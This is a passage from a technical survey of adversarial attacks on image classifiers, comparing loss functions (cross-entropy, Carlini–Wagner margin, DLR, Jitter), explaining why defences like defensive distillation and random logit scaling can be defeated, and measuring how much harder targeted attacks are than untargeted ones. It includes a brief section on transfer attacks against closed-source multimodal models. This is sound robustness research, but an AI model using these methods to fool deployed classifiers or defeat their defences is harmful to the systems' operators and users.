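A step that lowers this loss acts on the gaps between the target and all other classes at once, giving the most weight to the other classes with the highest probabilities. The weights add up to 1 − p_t. In an untargeted attack, the source class replaces the target in the formula, and the weights add up to 1 − p_y.

This difference matters when the classifier is very confident. For example, if the logits are (20, 5, 0) and the first class is the source, the other two classes have probabilities of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁹.

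| Attack | Logits | Cross-entropy gradient in the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | (20, 5, 0) | (−3 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁹) |
| Targeted at the second class | (20, 5, 0) | (1, −1, 2 × 10⁻⁹) |
| Targeted at the third class | (20, 5, 0) | (1, 3 × 10⁻⁷, −1) |
| Targeted at the second class, after success | (5, 20, 0) | (3 × 10⁻⁷, −3 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁹) |

A targeted attack starts with a strong gradient, whereas the untargeted attack starts with almost none. The targeted attack's gradient fades only as p_t approaches 1, when the attack has already succeeded, but the fading still matters to an attacker who wants the target class to lead by a wide margin. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) avoids the weak start by using a margin loss for its untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for its targeted ones.

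A small gradient by itself doesn't hinder the attack under an L-infinity budget, since PGD uses only the gradient's signs. But if the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1 and the other probabilities to 0, the calculated gradient is exactly zero and the pixels don't change.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

In their L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that works by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x') = max(max over k ≠ t of z_k(x') − z_t(x'), −κ)

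The first part of f is the target margin with its sign reversed. It is positive while another class scores higher than the target, and it falls as the target's score catches up. Once the target's score exceeds every other class's by the confidence constant κ, f stays at −κ, and the attack can only reduce the length of the change. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments, which puts the image right at the edge of the target class, while a larger κ moves it deeper inside.

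The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and reaching the target class. In the four-class example with C as the target, the gap to A starts at 2 and shrinks by 2 for each unit increase in x₂. The attacker minimises x₂² + c · max(2 − 2x₂, −κ). With κ = 0 and c = 0.5, the minimum is at x₂ = 0.5, only halfway to the boundary. With κ = 0 and any c of 1 or more, the minimum is on the boundary at x₂ = 1. With κ = 1 and any c of 1.5 or more, the minimum is at x₂ = 1.5, where C leads A by 1.

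In a deep network, a large c can make the change to the image unnecessarily long, because the first steps lower f almost regardless of length. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the changes grew longer. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each.

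The altered pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss creates flat areas, where a pixel beyond the limit has no gradient to move it back into range. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variables. They write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and let the optimiser adjust w freely.

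The L-infinity version needs another adjustment because the norm depends only on the largest change. Reducing that change can make another one the largest, and the search can oscillate between the two. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

Carlini and Wagner chose f after comparing seven losses. Four of them, tested on MNIST with the change of variables, show why it matters to work with logits:

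| Loss to minimise | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% |
| Highest other probability minus p_t, floored at 0 | 44% | 18% |
| 0.5 minus p_t, floored at 0 | 55% | 24% |
| Highest other logit minus z_t, floored at 0 | 100% | 100% |

The second and fourth losses make the same comparison, one with probabilities and the other with logits. The derivative of p_t with respect to z_t is p_t(1 − p_t), which is tiny at the start and much larger near the boundary. A constant large enough to change the image at the start is therefore far too large near the boundary. For the third loss, the average constant was about a million. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its changes for random targets were about 25% longer than those from the logit margin.

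The gradient of the logit margin is 1 for the leading rival's logit, −1 for the target's and 0 for the rest, however confident the classifier is. In an untargeted attack, a margin loss also tracks the strongest wrong class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* contrasts margin losses with losses that depend only on the source class, which let the search drift between wrong classes.

### Large logits and the DLR loss

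Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no prediction, but it can stop an attack that uses cross-entropy. Defensive distillation, an early defence, had this effect. During training, the defender divides the logits by a constant such as 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to fit its training labels. The defender then removes the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

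Distillation appeared to reduce the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradients had rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Their own attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient implies that a targeted attack should still have had a strong gradient at the start. The zeros probably appeared because the program rounded the smallest probabilities to zero before taking the logarithm. Dividing the logits by 100 also made an older cross-entropy attack work again.

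Margin losses avoid the exponentials, but their values still depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein remove the scale by dividing one gap by another. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which an untargeted attacker maximises, is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) is the highest logit, z_(2) the second highest, and so on. The targeted form, which an attacker also maximises, is

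targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4)))

The denominator has to change because the target may have the third-highest logit. With the first denominator, the loss would then be −(z_y − z_t)/(z_y − z_t), which is always −1, so its gradient is zero. The targeted form needs at least four classes.

For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with the first class as the source, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The denominator of the targeted form is 5 − ½(1 + 0) = 4.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 has these effects:

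| Quantity | Logits (5, 3, 1, 0) | Logits (500, 300, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 0.149 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 |
| Highest other logit minus z_y | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR, second class | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Targeted DLR, third class | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Targeted DLR, fourth class | −1.11 | −1.11 |

Croce and Hein compared the losses on each of their 43 models. Attacks using the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. DLR was therefore the safer choice, though the two losses gave similar average results with ordinary PGD.

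Another remedy is to rescale the logits before applying cross-entropy. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) build on an earlier loss that divides the logits by the gap between the highest two. For (20, 5, 0), this gives (1.33, 0.33, 0) and raises 1 − p_y from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.39. Their new loss then multiplies the rescaled logits by a constant T, chosen to make the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. With only two classes, this means maximising T/(1 + e^T), which peaks at 0.278 when T is about 1.28. The earlier loss is equivalent to using T = 1, which gives 0.269, so in this simple case nearly all the benefit comes from dividing by the gap rather than from choosing T. Yu and colleagues report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, margin or DLR losses on three image datasets, and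 their analysis covers both targeted and untargeted attacks.

Logits can also be so small that cross-entropy barely changes from one step to the next. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 defended CIFAR-10 models in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* and found two whose logits were so close to zero that no prediction had a probability above 0.51. Their Jitter loss divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by a constant and applies softmax. It then adds random noise to encourage the attack to try different wrong classes. The attack maximises the Euclidean distance between the result and the one-hot vector for the source class. Once an image fools the model, the attack also starts to reduce the size of the change.

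On one of the two models with small logits, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the model with 52.34% accuracy. Rescaling alone lowered this to 18.29%, adding the Euclidean distance lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. Jitter was the strongest of four losses on all 19 models, but on 16 of them it beat the next best by at most one percentage point. These attacks were untargeted. A targeted attack could use the same rescaling but would not benefit from trying different wrong classes.

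### Random logit scaling as a defence

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) defend a classifier by multiplying all its logits by a new random number at each query. The predicted label stays the same, but the margins vary between queries. A black-box attacker who compares margins to judge changes to the image may therefore keep bad changes and reject good ones.

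The researchers drew m from between 0.5 and 1,000 and tested the defence with an L-infinity budget of 12.75/255. The success rate of Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, fell from 100% to 43.05% on a CIFAR-10 model and to 48.52% on an ImageNet model. An attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, but in a separate CIFAR-10 test, averaging ten answers raised the success rate only from 36.34% to 42.53%. When m was between 0.5 and 10, averaging raised it from 40.48% to 55.48%.

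Averaging is a weak response to this defence because m cancels out of any ratio of logit gaps. For example, the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) have a DLR loss of −0.5 whatever m is. In the setting that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the model returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could compare queries by their DLR values and ignore m. The researchers acknowledge that the defence also does little against attackers who use only the predicted label. A white-box attacker can remove the scaling.

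### Beating the source class is not enough

The numerator of the targeted DLR loss compares the target only with the source class, so maximising it can push the image into a third class. In the four-class example, an attack that only pushes D's logit above A's keeps raising both x₁ and x₂. With a budget of 2.5, it ends at (2.5, 2.5), where the logits are 3 for A, 5 for D and 6 for C. The classifier predicts C, even though the targeted DLR loss is positive (0.67). PGD on the cross-entropy reached D within the same budget because its gradient also depends on C's logit.

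This counts as a success in a robustness test, where the attack targets one wrong class after another to find any error. Croce and Hein designed the targeted DLR loss for such tests. An attacker who needs the classifier to output D should use a loss based on the target margin, as Carlini and Wagner do.

### When a better loss means a worse attack

Even without rounding, cross-entropy can lead an attack away from an adversarial image. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for untargeted attacks. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two images. On the first, the source class has a probability of 0.11, one other class has 0.09 and the rest have 0.10 each. On the second, the source class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. Only the second image fools the classifier, but the cross-entropy of the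 source class is 2.21 on the first and 0.71 on the second, so an attacker who maximises it will choose the first.

In a targeted attack, the target's cross-entropy can be higher when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If the target has a probability of 0.45 and another class has 0.55, the attack fails with a cross-entropy of 0.80. If the target has 0.40 and two other classes have 0.30 each, the attack succeeds with a cross-entropy of 0.92. Only a value below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees success, because the target then has more than half of the probability.

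The target margin avoids this conflict because it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. Robey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for untargeted attacks: if an adversarial image exists within the budget, maximising z_j − z_y over all permitted changes and all wrong classes j will find one. Their attack, BETA, searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On robust CIFAR-10 models, it matched AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for measuring robustness. The proof assumes that the search finds the true maximum, but gradient steps on a deep network may miss it.

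A loss averaged over many images is even less reliable. Suppose that after the strongest possible attack, one classifier gets 99 images wrong by a margin of 0.1 and one image right by a margin of 100, while a second classifier gets all 100 right by 0.1. The average of the highest wrong logit minus z_y is −0.90 for the first and −0.10 for the second, so the classifier that gets 99% of the images wrong has the better loss.

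Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that this problem is general. To always rank classifiers in the same order as their robust error, a loss must equal a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses can all rank a classifier with almost 100% robust error above one with none. The theorems are about comparing classifiers, so they don't undermine using the target margin to attack a single image.

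Le and colleagues therefore measure errors directly. Their method searches for nearby misclassified images by following the margins of the highest-scoring wrong classes, then divides one shared budget among all the test images. It lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 25.19%, compared with 34.96% when they divided the budget among images from AutoAttack. With the usual limit of 8/255 for each image, AutoAttack was stronger, lowering accuracy to 55.54%, compared with 58.54% for their method.

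### Imbalanced gradients

A margin loss can still move an attack in the wrong direction if one of its two logits dominates the gradient. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input value that the attacker can move from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. At 0, increasing the value lowers the source logit quickly, while decreasing it raises the other logit slowly. The margin loss adds the two effects, so the attack moves to 2, where the classifier is still correct, even though the classifier would have chosen the other class at −2. The first-order estimate from the previous section would fail here too, since it uses the same gradient.

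Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance on the pixels where the two logits pull in opposite directions. They sum the gradient over the pixels where the source logit dominates, do the same where the wrong logit dominates, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, their margin decomposition attack either raises the wrong class's logit or lowers the source class's, alternating between restarts. It uses the full margin for the remaining 80 steps.

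The researchers tested 17 defended CIFAR-10 models with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of five of them under attack. For the last three columns, the attacks targeted each wrong class in turn, and any error counted as a success.

| Defence | PGD, untargeted | Margin | Targeted DLR | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
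| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.67% | 44.52% | 44.49% |

PGD made the first four defences look much stronger than standard adversarial training, but the last two columns show that these defences were weaker. Targeted DLR found nearly all the errors that margin decomposition found. Targeted DLR's lead over the plain margin may not be due to the loss alone, because the DLR attack also used Auto-PGD, whose large first steps can carry an image past a misleading gradient.

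Label smoothing appears to be one cause of the imbalance. It replaces one-hot labels with labels that give every wrong class some probability, which makes the wrong logits more equal and shrinks their gradients. Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary network with and without label smoothing. PGD reduced the accuracy of the network trained without it to 0%, but left the smoothed one at 10.86%. Margin decomposition reduced both to 0%, so the smoothed network still had adversarial images that PGD had missed.

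### Moving all the logits together

The Carlini–Wagner loss compares only two logits at a time, the target's and the highest of the others, and the class with that highest logit can change from step to step. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) accounts for every class in one calculation. It approximates the network as linear around the current image and finds the smallest L2 change that makes the target's logit at least as high as all the others. In the four-class example with D as the target, this single calculation gives (2, 1), the solution that PGD approached in a zigzag.

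Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits, and let d be a desired change in the logits. If the rows of J are independent, the smallest change to the pixels that produces d is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, with squared length dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d

The squared length measures how much the pixels change, and directions in which the logits respond slowly require larger changes. The attack chooses the d that needs the smallest pixel change to put the target class ahead, which reduces to a standard least-squares problem. If the resulting image doesn't reach the target class, the attack takes only a small step in that direction and recalculates J. Once an image reaches the target class, a binary search shortens the last change.

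Tondi and colleagues compared JMA with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 200 images of German traffic signs with random targets. The success rates were similar, at 81% for JMA and 82% for Carlini–Wagner. JMA took 7 seconds per image, compared with 1,885 for Carlini–Wagner, but its measured distortion was about twice as large. A larger step size raised JMA's success rate to 98% but increased the distortion further. The Carlini–Wagner attack had reached every target in Carlini and Wagner's tests, which used more optimisation steps and other datasets, so its 82% here may partly reflect the settings.

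JMA's advantage was clearer on classifiers that represent each class by a code spread over many outputs, where raising one logit is not enough. On traffic signs with such codes, JMA reached 98% of its targets in about 9 seconds per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack reached at most 31%, and an attack designed for these codes reached 93% but took about 39 minutes per image. With ordinary outputs and 2,000 classes, JMA reached 99% to 100% of its targets but took 160 to 446 seconds per image, because the least-squares problem grows with the number of classes.

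## How much harder is it to reach a chosen class than to cause any error?

A target's overhead is its targeted distance divided by the input margin. It is 1 for the nearest class and greater for any class farther away. Attacks only estimate these distances, so a measured overhead also depends on how well the attack's search worked.

### Easy, average and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under three norms. Their attacks reached every target they tried, so the averages include the difficult ones. The last two columns of the table show the average change for other targets divided by the average change for the easiest target.

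| Norm | Images | Easiest | Average | Hardest | Average ÷ easiest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| L-infinity | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
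| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| L0 (pixels) | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 8.5 | 108 |

The overhead was largest on ImageNet under every norm. Its 1,000 classes probably contribute, because having more classes makes it more likely that one lies very close to an image and another very far away. The number of classes can't be the only cause, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten and their overheads still differ. The true spread on ImageNet may be even wider, because the closest and farthest classes were chosen from samples of 100 classes, not all 1,000.

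The overhead also depends on the norm. The easiest ImageNet targets needed an L-infinity change of 0.004, which is one brightness step out of 255. A stored image can't change by less than that, so the overhead of 1.5 is probably too low. Under L0, an attack can change the most influential pixels first, so each further pixel closes less of the gap. This may be why the hardest ImageNet targets needed 5,200 pixels, 108 times as many as the easiest, though that is still only about 6% of the image.

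In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured success rates at a fixed budget. They changed a few pixels in each of 500 CIFAR-10 images per network and tried to reach each of the nine wrong classes separately.

| Network | Pixels changed | Images that reached at least one wrong class | Attempts that reached the chosen class |
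|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 1 | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| AllConv | 5 | 55.0% | 16.8% |
| Network in Network | 1 | 21.0% | 5.9% |
| Network in Network | 5 | 76.8% | 38.6% |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 44.6% | 22.8% |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 93.2% | 70.8% |

Changing five pixels could move a vulnerable image into an average of 2.8 of the nine wrong classes on AllConv and 6.8 on VGG-16. The gap between targeted and untargeted success rates depends heavily on the perturbation budget. If the budget is large enough to reach even the farthest class, both rates are 100%, no matter how much more perturbation the targeted attack needs.

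### Hardness by pair of digits

An average over targets hides which classes are difficult. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, measured the cost of every pair of source and target digits on MNIST. Their attack, later known as JSMA, brightens two pixels at a time:

1. Calculate how each of the ten logits responds to each pixel.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up their effects on the target's logit and, separately, on all the other logits.
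3. Among the pairs that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the others, choose the pair for which the product of the two effects is largest in size.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
5. Repeat until the network predicts the target or the attack has changed 14.5% of the pixels.

Choosing pixels in pairs allows one pixel to make up for a flaw in the other. For example, suppose changing one pixel has an effect of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the other classes, while changing another has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither change alone both raises the target and lowers the other classes, but together they do, with effects of 4.5 and −5.9.

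The researchers tried to make the classifier mistake each of 10,000 test images for each of the nine wrong digits. They succeeded 97% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

To combine success and distortion in one number, Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. The hardness of a pair is

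H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that rate. A pair that the attack never managed would have a hardness of zero, because its success rate would never rise. This flaw probably had little effect here, since the attack eventually reached almost every target.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. For the harder pairs of source and target classes, leaving the source class took more pixel changes than usual. After that, reaching the target took a similar number for every pair. They connect this to the network being more confident about some digits than others.

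Confidence in the source class can explain why some digits are hard to leave, but not why 1 and 7 are hard to reach, because an image of an 8 starts with the same confidence whichever target the attacker chooses. But the attack selects pixels for a particular target, and for some targets those pixels may lower the source's score only slowly. In that case, the amount of change needed to leave the source class already includes part of the difficulty of reaching the target.

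How the attack changes pixels may also matter. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a black background, so an attack that only brightens pixels can add strokes but not erase them. Adding strokes can turn a 1 into an 8 more easily than an 8 into a 1. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network classified a completely black image as a 1 and a completely white one as an 8, which fits this explanation. Their own attacks could also darken pixels, and the hardest change among their examples was from a 7 to a 6.

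A weaker attack can also exaggerate how much harder it is to reach a chosen class. When Carlini and Wagner tested two versions of JSMA on MNIST, the hardest targets required changing about six and nine times as many pixels as the easiest. With their own L0 attack, the ratio was 3.9.

### Does the overhead shrink in larger images?

ImageNet images are much larger than those in MNIST or CIFAR-10, but they also have different content and more classes. To separate the effect of size from that of content, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank three sets of high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

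At each resolution, the researchers trained four kinds of network, each with no defence and with three defences, for a total of 192 models. They attacked each model with L2 gradient steps, effectively without a budget, and stopped as soon as the attack succeeded. For each image set and resolution, they chose the model that best resisted untargeted attacks and attacked it with every class as the target.

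They measure distortion as mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 length divided by the number of values. The table shows the ratio of the MSE at which 90% of targeted attacks succeeded to the MSE at which 90% of untargeted attacks did. The numbers in brackets are the square roots of these ratios, which are the ratios of L2 distances.

| Image set | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
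| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

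Reaching an average target took 1.5 to 2 times the L2 distance needed to cause any error, and reaching the hardest target took 1.7 to 2.6 times. On Food-30 at the highest resolution, causing any error took a root-mean-square change of about 1.9 brightness steps per value, and reaching a chosen class took about 3.1. At the lowest resolution, the changes were 4.5 and 8.5 steps.

Food-30 gives the clearest evidence that the overhead shrinks as resolution increases, because the same kind of network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four resolutions. On VegSeed, the researchers attacked an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes, so the fall in the ratio from 3.82 to 3.32 may be partly due to the change of network. The ratio still fell from 3.32 to 2.25 from 128 pixels onward, where the network stayed the same.

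ResynthDB shows no steady trend. Which model was most robust changed twice, and the most robust one at 400 pixels shrinks every image to 224 pixels before classifying it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the ratio is also more sensitive to numerical errors there, because the changes are so small.

The researchers also note that the absolute difference between targeted and untargeted MSE fell on all three image sets as image size increased. This is weaker evidence, because both kinds of attack needed less distortion per value in larger images. On ResynthDB, the difference fell from 1.75 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, even though the ratio was higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The attack settings may also have affected the ratios, since the researchers tuned the step size for untargeted attacks but fixed it at 0.01 for targeted ones. If the fixed step suited some models worse than others,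 part of the measured overhead comes from the search.

### The concentration argument

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the overhead shrinks toward zero as images grow. The proof uses concentration of measure, a property of spaces with many dimensions. An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. If a region fills at least half of this cube, the points more than ε away from it fill at most e^(−πε²) of the cube, however large n is. For ε = 2, that is about 3.5 millionths. In a cube with 150,528 dimensions, opposite corners are about 388 apart, so 2 is a tiny distance.

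This property leads directly to a result about untargeted attacks. If the source class's region fills less than half of the cube, the other classes together fill more than half, so nearly every point lies close to an error. A single target class usually fills much less than half, so the targeted result needs an extra step and two premises:

- Each class's region in the classifier fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, and V₀ stays the same as n grows.
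- The probability density of the source class's images never exceeds a bound U, where a density of 1 means that images are spread evenly over the whole cube.

The proof first widens the target region by ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π), which is enough to make it fill half of the cube. If the widened region filled less than half, the points outside it would fill more than half, and the points more than ε₀ away from those would fill at most e^(−πε₀²) = V₀. These points include the whole target region, but a slightly larger ε₀ would make their volume smaller than the target region's, which is impossible.

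Widening the region by a further ε leaves out at most e^(−πε²) of the cube. Since the source class's density is at most U, at most Ue^(−πε²) of its images lie outside the widened region. The rest can reach the target within a distance of ε + ε₀.

The extra distance ε₀ doesn't depend on n, the number of values. For a fixed MSE γ, the distance ε = √(nγ) grows with n. The ratio (ε + ε₀)/ε therefore approaches 1 as n increases, and so does its square, the ratio of the MSEs.

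For images of realistic size, the bound still allows a large overhead. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes of equal volume and takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. For an MSE of 10⁻⁵, ε is 1.23 and ε₀ is 1.48. The bound stated in the theorem's proof is

(1 + 2ε₀/ε)² = 11.7

so a targeted attack could need 11.7 times the MSE. The factor of 2 isn't necessary, and without it the result is 4.9. Even with this tighter bound, bringing the overhead below 10% at the same MSE would take images with about 92 million values.

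The theorem's probability guarantee is also uninformative at the distortion in this example. If the images of each true class occupy one thousandth of the cube, their density averages 1,000 there, so U is at least 1,000. The guaranteed probability is then at most 1 − 1,000e^(−4.73), or about −7.8, and probabilities can't be negative.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' own measurements show that real images violate the second premise far more severely. For each class, they enclosed the images in a box aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For VegSeed, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. If a class's images fit inside such a box, their density must reach at least e^(λn), which grows exponentially with image size.

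For the theorem to apply, πγ would have to exceed λ. With λ = 0.80, the MSE would have to be above 0.25, equivalent to changing each value by about half of its full range. The attacks needed MSEs between roughly 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The values of λ are uncertain because the researchers had only a few hundred original images for most classes and generated variants to get at least 30,000 per class. But at λ = 0.80, the required MSE is more than a thousand times the measured ones.

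The premises also don't account for the distances the attack found on Food-30. If 30 classes had equal volumes and spread their images as evenly as possible, the proof implies that 90% of images would be within an L2 distance of 2.4 of any chosen class. The attack on 400-pixel images needed a distance of 8.5 to reach 90% of its targets. This doesn't refute the premises, because an attack can miss closer examples.

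The first premise is also questionable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give every class a substantial share of the cube, but if the real images of a class occupy an extremely small volume, a classifier can label them all correctly while giving that class almost no volume. Most of the cube consists of images that look like noise, and accuracy on photographs doesn't determine how a classifier assigns those images to classes.

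Knowing that images are packed into small volumes isn't enough to tell whether adversarial examples are avoidable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found this kind of packing, but the classes must also be far enough apart. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. The falling overhead on Food-30 may therefore have more to do with how networks learn from larger images than with the geometry of the cube, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave this question open.

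### Which pairs of classes resist?

Presumably, an attack can make a classifier mistake one dog breed for another more easily than a dog for a bus. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, tested this idea on three ImageNet classifiers with five attacks. For each source class, they chose the targets with the most similar and least similar names. They measured similarity with the language models BERT and TinyLlama, with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, and with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree.

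| Measure of similarity | Average targeted success, most similar class | Average targeted success, least similar class |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| TinyLlama | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| CLIP | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| WordNet | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Similar targets were easier to reach under all four measures, but the averages combine very different attacks. PGD reached 99% to 100% of its targets whether they were similar or not. The fast gradient sign method reached 12% to 27% of the similar targets chosen with CLIP and at most 1% of the dissimilar ones. Similarity mattered most when the attack was weak. PGD's near-perfect success shows that nearly all targets were close enough to reach within the budget, but some could still have been closer than others.

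The paper's printed formula for targeted success has its sign reversed, so it counts images that did not end up in the target class. The reported numbers must follow the usual definition, which counts images that did. In one case, the fast gradient sign method changed the label on 88% of images and had a targeted success rate of 1%. If that 1% were the share of failures, the attack would have reached the target class on 99% of images while changing the label on only 88%, which is impossible.

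Similarity is also symmetric, but the difficulty of an attack is not. In *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) drew scratches on CIFAR-10 images and adjusted their colours using only the network's output probabilities. They measured the average number of queries needed for each pair of classes.

| Pair | Queries in this direction | Queries in the reverse direction |
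|---|---|---|
| Car to deer | 6,393 | 1,480 |
| Plane to ship | 3,157 | 704 |
| Car to truck | 2,462 | 1,400 |
| Plane to bird | 1,456 | 889 |
| Cat to dog | 1,169 | 677 |

Deer images were the easiest to turn into another class, but deer and ship were the two hardest classes to reach. Jere and colleagues suggest that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, are easier to confuse. They acknowledge that WordNet misses some relevant similarities, such as birds and planes both appearing in the sky. But turning a car into a deer took more than four times as many queries as the reverse, which no symmetric measure of similarity could explain. Queries measure the effort of a particular search, so these ratios are not ratios of distances.

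A more recent result suggests that similarity can have very little effect. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked 12 multimodal models, which answer questions about images in text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker chose a target image instead. An attack succeeded if a separate language model judged that the descriptions of the altered image and the target image matched.

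Jia and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar each original image was to its target image. The average similarity was 0.474 to 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones. It was higher for successful attacks on all 12 models, by at most 0.015. The attack doesn't use the model under test to build its images, so the 12 comparisons probably share many image pairs and may not be independent. The researchers describe the result as an association and don't claim that greater similarity makes attacks more likely to succeed.

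### Is similarity a stand-in for a small margin?

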